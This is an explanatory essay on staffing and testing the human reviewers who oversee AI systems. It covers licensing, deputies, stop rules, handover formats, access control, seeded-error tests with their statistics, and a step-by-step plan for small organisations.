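A plant must notify the commission within 30 days when a licensed operator leaves. The commission also stations its own inspectors at operating plants, so an unlicensed replacement would have to deceive the rest of the crew and perhaps an inspector. The commission can fine the plant or revoke licences, and a wilful violation can lead to criminal prosecution. Some of these details may change because a 2025 executive order requires the commission to revise its regulations.

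### The cost of licensing AI overseers

Staffing four posts around the clock all year takes 4 × 8,760 = 35,040 hours of work. If each employee works 1,800 hours a year, a plant needs about 20 licensed people. If each spends a sixth of those hours in training, it needs about 23. The owner must also pay for simulators, instructors and examinations. A bank with one reviewer would need fewer people, but it would still need a second licensed person or have to stop making loan decisions when the first was away.

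Reactors also change more slowly than AI systems, so operators can train for years on a simulator that closely matches their control room. If a credit model is updated every month, a licence to review one version would soon be out of date, and a licence for all versions might not show that the reviewer understands the current one.

To set a fair test, examiners need to know the right answers. In face comparison, they can use photographs of people whose identities they already know. Testing whether someone can pick the better of two chatbot answers is much harder when experts disagree. Even where right answers exist, a licence based on a poor test could give false reassurance, since a course certificate may be weak evidence of skill.

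Stopping work also has different consequences in different settings. A nuclear plant that lacks a crew can shut down its reactor, and the grid can usually get electricity elsewhere. If a welfare office stops making decisions, people may go without money for food, so a government could reasonably allow an unlicensed substitute to approve a benefit but not to refuse one.

The safety record of nuclear plants doesn't show how much personal licences help, because plants also have automatic shutdown systems, detailed procedures and frequent inspections. Still, some of the licensing rules would be easy to copy. Even without a national licence, a police force could cancel a reviewer's approval when the reviewer changes jobs or hasn't reviewed a match for three months.

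### Green's case against relying on overseers

Rules about who may oversee an automated system are based on the assumption that the right person can make it safer. Green (2022) disputes this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green examined 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency can defend a bad system by pointing to the person who checks it, and the supplier can blame that person when something goes wrong.

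On this view, the bank's main mistake may have come before Friday. If the trained employee couldn't reliably spot bad scores either, the resignation changes little, and training the new colleague would only make a bad system look legitimate again. Green proposes requiring an agency first to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

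The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) largely agrees that oversight can lend legitimacy to defective systems. It recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, and says authorities should ban unlawful systems instead of asking reviewers to correct them. Its example of a system to reject outright is emotion recognition in recruitment, where training reviewers would not fix the underlying problem.

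Green's argument is strongest for systems like Robodebt, whose basic method was wrong, and weaker for useful systems that make occasional mistakes. Facial examiners and very experienced radiologists caught many more errors than less skilled people did, so it matters who oversees the system. Removing the oversight requirement could also leave people worse off if agencies kept using the same algorithms without any reviewer. Green could reply that agencies shouldn't get permission to use those algorithms at all.

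Another weakness of approving a system before adoption is that staff change afterwards. Suppose a council approves a system after tests show that its reviewers catch 70 percent of errors. If their replacements catch only 50 percent, the system is now less safe than the one that was approved. The council could solve this by making its approval depend on regular tests of the current reviewers.

### Laux's institutionalised distrust

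In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) starts from a similar doubt about overseers but proposes designing institutions to account for it. Democracies limit terms of office and let courts review decisions because officials may be mistaken or self-interested. Laux would apply the same approach to the people who oversee AI.

The EDPS summarises the proposal in six principles. Under these, organisations should justify their use of the system, limit how long people hold oversight roles, involve several people in decisions, and define each body's powers narrowly. People should be able to challenge decisions in court, and organisations should publish information about how oversight works, including how well it performs in tests.

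Several of these would help with the bank's problem without requiring it to trust the departing employee, the replacement or their manager. A second reviewer might notice on Monday that the new colleague approves everything, and published test results could reveal a decline over the following months. A rejected applicant's lawyer could ask in court who made the decision and what training that person had.

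Term limits would mean replacing reviewers more often. Evidence from auditing suggests that planned rotation can improve checking when the successor is also qualified, but a bank that rotated reviewers without training their successors would regularly put untrained people in the role. If a bank uses several reviewers, each may assume that another has looked carefully. Having them record their answers before seeing anyone else's would reduce this risk.

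The EDPS objects that if an organisation's norms are biased, adding more of its employees may only reproduce the bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals saw their role as representing their employer, so two of them could easily agree on the same unfair decision. In that case, outside reviewers or a court may help more than a second colleague. Laux accepts that the principles can't guarantee a risk-free system and describes them as scaffolding for local arrangements.

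Laux also distinguishes oversight that is part of making a decision from oversight that corrects a decision already made. The difference affects how quickly anyone notices that reviewers are missing. If a bank requires a reviewer's signature on every loan, applications pile up as soon as the reviewers are gone, and the bank has a strong reason to let anyone sign. If software decides and reviewers only correct its mistakes, lending continues as usual, and the bank may not notice for weeks that nobody is checking the decisions.

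## Handover, access control and testing of replacements

The bank whose trained reviewer left on a Friday could have prepared for the vacancy in several ways, each of which requires resources and can fail. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals and airports, so it applies only indirectly to people who check an AI system.

### A deputy with the same qualifications

The most direct preparation is to name a deputy who meets the same requirements as the reviewer and has an account in their own name. If the reviewer is away on 10 percent of the bank's 250 working days and there is no deputy, the bank has no qualified reviewer on 25 days a year. If a deputy is also away 10 percent of the time and their absences are unrelated, both are away on 1 percent of days, or two or three a year. The figure will be higher if both take time off in August, so someone has to coordinate their holidays.

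Changing the person in charge might itself cause mistakes, even if both people are well qualified. *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (2022) reports a randomised trial of such changes in 12 German centres. Of 1,817 patients who had major surgery, half were assigned to keep the same anaesthesia clinician and half to have another clinician take over completely. Within 30 days, 30 percent of the handover group had died, returned to hospital or suffered a serious complication, compared with 33 percent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6.8 percentage points in favour of handovers to 1.9 points against them.

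Earlier observational studies had linked these handovers to higher mortality, perhaps because long, difficult operations are more likely to outlast a shift. The trial avoids that problem, but according to Rethinking Clinical Trials, it left out nights and weekends, and the clinicians in the room were trainees or specialists who worked under a supervising anaesthetist. It therefore supports replacing one suitable person with another during normal hours, but provides little evidence about untrained replacements or handovers at night and on weekends.

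The bank has to pay to train a deputy as well as the main reviewer, and the deputy needs regular practice. A deputy who reviews every fifth working day gets about 50 days of practice a year, and the bank can compare the two reviewers' decisions. A deputy who never reviews anything may be little better prepared than an untrained colleague.

### When nobody qualified is available

A stop rule makes the software hold its outputs until a qualified reviewer signs in, much as a nuclear plant has to shut down if it cannot staff its control room. Many trains have a simpler version that applies the brakes if the driver stops responding, but it doesn't check whether the person at the controls can drive a train. A stop rule for AI oversight has to check who the reviewer is as well as whether someone is there.

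Suppose the bank receives 80 applications a day and the software scores 5 percent of them wrongly. A qualified reviewer who catches 70 percent of the errors misses about 1.2 a day, while a stand-in who approves everything misses all four. Stopping for three days instead of using the stand-in therefore prevents about eight mistakes but leaves 240 applicants waiting. If the reviewer can handle 20 more applications a day than usually arrive, clearing the backlog takes 12 working days, and the reviewer may start to rush.

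Whether holding every loan decision is worthwhile depends on what the mistakes would cost. As a compromise, the bank could hold only large loans and refusals, and let small approvals through and check them later. It should also decide in advance who may make an exception, because a manager with 240 angry applicants will be tempted to lend someone a password. Having a deputy makes the stop rule easier to keep, because the bank will seldom have to use it.

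### What background checks predict

Before giving a candidate access, the bank can verify their identity, ask about conflicts of interest and look for a criminal record. The identity check shows whether the training certificate belongs to the candidate, and the declaration of interests lets the bank keep a reviewer away from a relative's loan. A criminal record is a much less direct guide to how someone will behave as a reviewer.

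Studies of other jobs give only weak support for relying on criminal record checks. *Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?* (Lundquist, Pager and Strader, 2018) compared US military recruits with and without criminal records. Those with felony records were no more likely to leave because of poor performance, and they were promoted faster. But the military had reviewed each of them individually before accepting them, so they were probably more reliable than the average person with a felony record. *Criminal background and job performance* (Minor, Persico and Weiss, 2018) found slightly more dismissals for misconduct among employees with records, but only in sales jobs. Neither study measured how carefully people check an automated system.

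Even a check with some predictive value makes many mistakes when misconduct is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates would abuse the role, and a check flags 30 percent of them and 10 percent of everyone else. It flags three future offenders and 99 people who would have behaved well, and it misses seven offenders. An employer who treats a clean result as proof of reliability may watch those seven less closely.

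Changing an overseer's job can reduce risks that a background check does not address. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that nobody who benefits from an output's approval should oversee it. Their position paper does not test this, but the reasoning is sound. A loan officer who earns commission on each loan has a reason to approve bad ones, even with a clean background check.

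### Handing over the work

A new reviewer needs to know about unfinished cases and the system's recent faults. Hospitals have a similar problem at every change of shift, and the best-studied solution is I-PASS, a standard five-part format for handing patients from one doctor to the next. An organisation could adapt it for reviewers.

| I-PASS element | In a hospital | A possible version for an AI overseer |
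|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | Which pending cases could do serious harm soon |
| Patient summary | History and current treatment | The system's version, known faults and recent changes |
| Action list | Tasks still to do | Overrides and questions still awaiting an answer |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong and what to do then | Signs of a new fault, and when to stop the system |
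| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor restates the information | The new reviewer explains the cases and risks back |

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports on nine children's residency programmes in the United States and Canada that adopted I-PASS. Junior doctors attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, and senior doctors watched their handovers and gave feedback. The researchers measured errors for six months before the change and for the same six months of the year afterwards, across 10,740 admissions.

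| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm that doctors could have prevented | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that doctors could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Medical errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm by 30 percent. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, as one would expect if better handovers caused the improvement. Once the doctors had learned the format, handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4.

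The study had no control group, so other changes over the same period could have contributed to the fall in errors. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether I-PASS was already in use, although the two doctors who classified each suspected error did not. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine sites, and medication errors, the most common kind, did not fall significantly. The hospitals also introduced the format, training and feedback together, so nobody can tell how much the format would achieve alone.

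Later studies found that handovers improved, but the evidence on harm is less clear. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, extended the programme to 32 hospitals, where reports of harm from bad handovers fell by 47 percent. The junior doctors supplied those reports themselves, and several of the researchers hold shares in a company that sells I-PASS training, though statisticians with no ties to the company analysed the data. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that handovers were still better after 18 months, but that readmissions had not changed significantly.

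The last step of I-PASS matters because people often sign for instructions they haven't understood. GAO's *Aviation Security* describes "read and sign" binders at nine of the ten airports whose staff it interviewed. Airport security officers signed to confirm they had read a change in procedure, but they told GAO that this did not ensure they could carry it out. Asking a new reviewer to explain how they would handle a known fault takes a few minutes longer than collecting a signature, but it is a much better test of whether they understand the instructions.

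Doctors use I-PASS, a structured handover method, to transfer patients to colleagues who are already trained. A good handover gives a qualified replacement the information they need about current cases, but it can't supply the training that an unqualified one lacks. It also requires the outgoing reviewer to be present. If reviewers may leave without notice, the organisation needs a running list of faults and open cases that others can read.

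### Access only after training

Software can enforce a training requirement by refusing to open an account for anyone without a training certificate. HSI had required training for Clearview AI but had not checked that every user completed it. In June 2024 it adopted the Clearview Account Validation and Verification Process, which lets only trained staff create an account and includes a yearly review. GAO concluded that this procedure left HSI better placed to limit the risks from untrained users, but it did not compare how many false matches users accepted before and after the change.

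The lock adds a little work and delay, because someone has to keep the list of certificates up to date and new investigators have to wait for the course. A trained user can still lend out a password, and a certificate from a short course may be weak evidence of skill. If a certificate lapses just after the yearly review, its holder could keep using the software for almost a year. Setting each account to expire on the same date as its owner's certificate would prevent this.

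Automatic expiry also helps because headquarters may not notice when training lapses. HSToday, a news site about homeland security, reports a GAO finding that the share of screeners who complied with training requirements fell by 15 to 26 percentage points at five American airports in 2018. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, told GAO that it had been unaware of the drop. If expired certificates had locked screeners out, managers at those airports would have noticed quickly, but they might have had too few screeners to keep every lane open.

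### Practice under supervision

A newcomer can start by reviewing real cases while a qualified colleague makes the final decision. The newcomer should record an answer before seeing the colleague's or, where practical, the software's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend committing to an answer first to prevent anchoring, in which people's judgments shift towards the first answer they see. Doing so also gives the supervisor a record of what the newcomer would have done alone.

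Newcomers would learn more in less time if their training included old cases in which the software was wrong, because ordinary cases contain few errors. If 1 percent of outputs are wrong, a newcomer who reviews 300 will see three errors on average, and has a 5 percent chance of seeing none. At five minutes a case, the reviews take 25 hours of the newcomer's time and perhaps as much of the supervisor's.

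Research on faces offers some support for supervision, since mentoring may explain part of the specialists' advantage over ordinary passport officers. But a mentor can also pass on bad habits. If the supervisor always ignores a certain warning, the newcomer will probably learn to ignore it too, and their agreement will look like success. A test with known answers can expose mistakes they share.

### Checking who signed

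Once the replacement can approve outputs, the organisation needs to know that this person is the one approving them. It can require a password and a personal smart card or fingerprint for each approval. If this takes ten seconds and a reviewer approves 200 outputs a day, it adds about 33 minutes of work. Asking only at the start of each shift takes less time, but a colleague can then take over the session and approve outputs under the replacement's name.

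A fingerprint check shows who approved an output, but the approver may have relied on someone else's reading, as prosecutors alleged in the radiology cases. Collecting fingerprints also creates sensitive data that the employer has to protect. For low-risk work, personal accounts and a rule against sharing them may be enough.

A name on a finished document is much weaker evidence of who did the work. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a court case in which AI-generated transcripts carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, although she had neither typed nor certified them. The opposing lawyers discovered this by obtaining an independent transcript, which differed in 39 places, and then contacting her.

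Hopkins, who works in the British public sector, also describes a Florida lawyer who told a court that he had found and corrected invented citations in an AI draft, but that the uncorrected draft was filed anyway. Approving one version of a document doesn't help if a different version is sent. Software can prevent this by storing a hash, a short code calculated from the document's contents, with each approval. If someone tries to send a different version, its hash won't match and the software can refuse to send it.

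### Airport screening and seeded errors

The checks so far establish who the reviewer is and how they prepared. Planting known errors in the reviewer's work tests whether they catch mistakes. In the airport version, called threat image projection, screeners also learn whether they spotted the fictional gun, knife or bomb. They seldom get such feedback from real work because real bombs are rare.

Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before resuming work. In the United States, airport security managers must check scores every month and send anyone below a secret target for more training, according to GAO. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest that people who miss errors while overseeing AI agents take a break, switch tasks or retrain.

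Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of the fake threats projected into X-ray images of baggage. Earlier studies had found rates of about 80 and 90 percent. But screeners may recognise some of the images as fake. When 51 screeners rated 600 of them, they judged that 34 percent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65 percent of images with loose items in a tray but only 8 percent of those with a bag.

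Unrealistic tests could make screeners look better than they are. If screeners caught every unrealistic threat and scored 88 percent overall, they caught only (0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66, or about 82 percent, of the realistic ones. The true effect is probably smaller, because an odd-looking image isn't always easy to spot. An organisation that seeds AI outputs with invented errors could have the same problem. Real mistakes that an earlier reviewer caught would be more convincing, but they leave out the kinds that nobody caught.

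Good results on projected images also don't guarantee a secure checkpoint, because the images test only the person at the screen and can't reveal a broken scanner or a bad search procedure. DHS OIG, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, sent auditors with no special training through checkpoints at eight American airports and called the results "disappointing and troubling". The auditors found failures of technology and procedure as well as human error.

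The scores are useful only if someone collects them. HSToday quotes GAO's finding that airports reported the scores incompletely every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. GAO (2016) recommended that airports submit complete scores, by hand if necessary, and has since closed that recommendation as implemented.

Outside airports, a seeded case can have real effects. If a reviewer approves a fictional loan application, the bank must remove it before paying out any money. If the seeded error is a wrong score for a real applicant, the bank must restore the correct score before deciding on the application. Someone other than the reviewer therefore has to keep a list of the seeded cases and make sure that none of them takes effect.

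### The American test for cervical-smear readers

The United States also tests the people who look for signs of cancer in cervical smears. Congress required the test in 1988 after press reports of careless laboratories, but national testing began only in 2005. Every year, each reader must examine ten slides in two hours and score at least 90 percent. Anyone who reports a slide with a severe abnormality as normal fails automatically.

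A reader who fails can retake the test with another ten slides. After a second failure, the reader needs further training, and the laboratory has to recheck their slides until they pass a 20-slide test. Anyone who fails that test must stop reading smears and complete at least 35 hours of education before another attempt. Because the rules reduce a reader's authority in stages, a laboratory has time to arrange cover.

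In the first year, about 9 percent of readers failed the test on their first attempt. The failure rate was about 7 percent among cytotechnologists, the specialists who normally read the slides first, and about 10 percent among pathologists who worked with them. Among pathologists who read slides without a cytotechnologist's help, it was about a third. These pathologists were qualified doctors and the rules allowed them to do this work, but cytotechnologists do it all day. The difference suggests that a medical degree is a poor substitute for practice at this task, although the pathologists may have found the unfamiliar test format harder.

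Critics object that ten slides are too few. If a reader gets each slide right 95 percent of the time, the chance of at least nine correct answers is 91 percent, so about one good reader in eleven fails. A reader who gets each slide right only 80 percent of the time has a 38 percent chance of passing, or 61 percent with a second attempt. The automatic failure for a severe miss would change these figures somewhat.

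Pathologists have also complained that the exam tests each person alone, while a laboratory relies on several people and rechecks some of its normal slides. The exam may therefore underestimate how well the laboratory protects patients. A high pass rate also does not show that laboratories miss fewer cancers than they did before 2005.

### How many seeded errors are enough

A test of 20 seeded errors has a similar problem. If a reviewer catches each error with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least 14 is

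P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k errors the reviewer catches.

| True detection rate | Chance of catching at least 14 of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 70% | 61% |
| 80% | 91% |
| 90% | 99.8% |

This test keeps out most reviewers who catch only half of the errors, but it also fails 39 percent of those who catch 70 percent. Lowering the pass mark to 12 would pass 89 percent of the better group and 25 percent of the worse one. Allowing three attempts at the original pass mark would give a reviewer who catches half of the errors a 16 percent chance of passing at least once.

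Comparing old and new reviewers takes more errors. Suppose one group catches 70 percent and the other 50 percent. The organisation wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference (the test's power), and a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference if there is none (its significance level). The number of seeded errors each group must review is approximately

n = [1.96 √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

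The 0.6 is the average of the two detection rates. The other two values are points on the standard bell curve: 1.96 corresponds to the chosen significance level, allowing for a difference in either direction, and 0.84 corresponds to the power.

If the bank's new reviewer handles 50 outputs a day and one of them is a seeded error, reaching 93 seeded errors takes more than four months. By then the newcomer may have learned the job or done considerable damage. Testing the reviewer before the handover gives a result sooner, and seeded errors in daily work can then show whether performance holds up. If each group has several reviewers, 93 seeded errors may not be enough, because one unusually weak reviewer can lower the whole group's score.

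### Counting false alarms

Threat image projection measures only the share of threats that screeners catch, so a screener who sent every bag for a search would score 100 percent. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* avoids this problem with a test of 128 images, half of which contain a prohibited item. The researchers could therefore count both missed items and false alarms among the 124 screeners who took the test.

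False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Share of rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, false-alarm rate 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Catches 70%, false-alarm rate 1% | 70 | 99 | 41% |

The first reviewer catches ten more errors and wrongly rejects 396 more correct outputs. The extra detections may justify the extra false alarms if the errors are missed cancers, but may not if they are minor mistakes in a form. An organisation that measures only detection can't weigh one against the other. False alarms are easier to measure than detection in daily work, because a second person can recheck the rejected outputs without reading all the approved ones.

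### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People who seldom see an error become less ready to report one. Evans, Tambouret and colleagues (2011), in *Prevalence of Abnormalities Influences Cytologists' Error Rates in Screening for Cervical Cancer*, showed images of cells to professional readers of cervical smears. A group in Boston missed 17 percent of the abnormal images when half of all the images were abnormal, and 30 percent when abnormal images were rare. For a group in England, who saw different images, the share missed rose from 27 to 42 percent.

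Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute the effect in baggage screening to a shift in response bias. Suppose the careful reviewer from the first section's table keeps the same sensitivity but becomes less willing to object, so that the bias, c, rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The detection rate would then fall from 80 to 60 percent and the false-alarm rate from 10 to 3 percent.

This supports what White and colleagues suspected, that passport staff perform worse at work than in the researchers' test. A more realistic test would hide 20 errors among 1,000 outputs, but checking them at one minute per output would take almost 17 hours. Planting errors in daily work avoids the extra reading. It also makes errors more common, which may itself improve detection. If so, the benefit could disappear when errors are no longer planted.

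### Approval rates and review times

Approval rates and review times, which managers may prefer because the software already records them, can hide large differences in how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are wrong. One reviewer rejects eight wrong outputs and two correct ones. Another rejects every tenth output without reading it, rejecting about one wrong output and nine correct ones. Both approve 90 percent of outputs, but the first catches 80 percent of the errors and the second about 10 percent.

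Review times are just as ambiguous. Reviewers may speed up because they have learned the job or because they have stopped reading, and a slow review may reflect careful work or a screen left open during a phone call. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for combinations, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the case is more complex. Both patterns justify a closer look, but a reviewer who has become more skilled could also produce the first.

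Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may use the data for other purposes. It is also subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it. If the bank rewards long reviews, reviewers can wait before they click. Seeded errors are harder to game if reviewers can't recognise them and the bank also counts false alarms.

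### An order for a small organisation

A small office that uses AI can't adopt all of these measures at once. The order below starts with those that need few resources or can't be put in place later.

1. Ask the current reviewer to start a list of the system's faults and to save every wrong output they catch. Nobody can easily reconstruct this after the reviewer leaves, and the saved errors will provide material for training and tests.
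2. Name a deputy and give both people their own accounts. This comes before the stop rule because an office with only one reviewer would otherwise have to stop whenever that person fell ill, and would soon start sharing passwords.
3. Decide which outputs must wait when neither is available and who may allow an exception. It is easier to agree on this before there is a queue.
4. Close the accounts of everyone else, and give the remaining ones an expiry date. In a small office, one person can do this by hand in an afternoon.
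5. Test the reviewer and the deputy on 20 saved errors mixed with 40 correct outputs. At three minutes each, this takes three hours. The results give the office something to compare a replacement with, and they may show that the current reviewer needs help too.
6. When a replacement arrives, check their identity and conflicts of interest, then go through the handover and a period of supervised practice. Give them a test they haven't seen before, and let them approve low-risk outputs alone first.

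The reviewer may remember some of the errors they caught, so their own test should use errors that the deputy or an auditor found. Because the test has only 20 errors, the office should give anyone who narrowly fails more practice and another test, and keep anyone who scores very low off the job.

Fingerprint readers and continuous seeding can wait. If an office reviews 20 outputs a day and 2 percent of them are seeded errors, it would collect about eight seeded errors a month and need almost a year to reach 93. Until then, having a second person recheck a few of each week's approvals and rejections would probably be a better use of its time.
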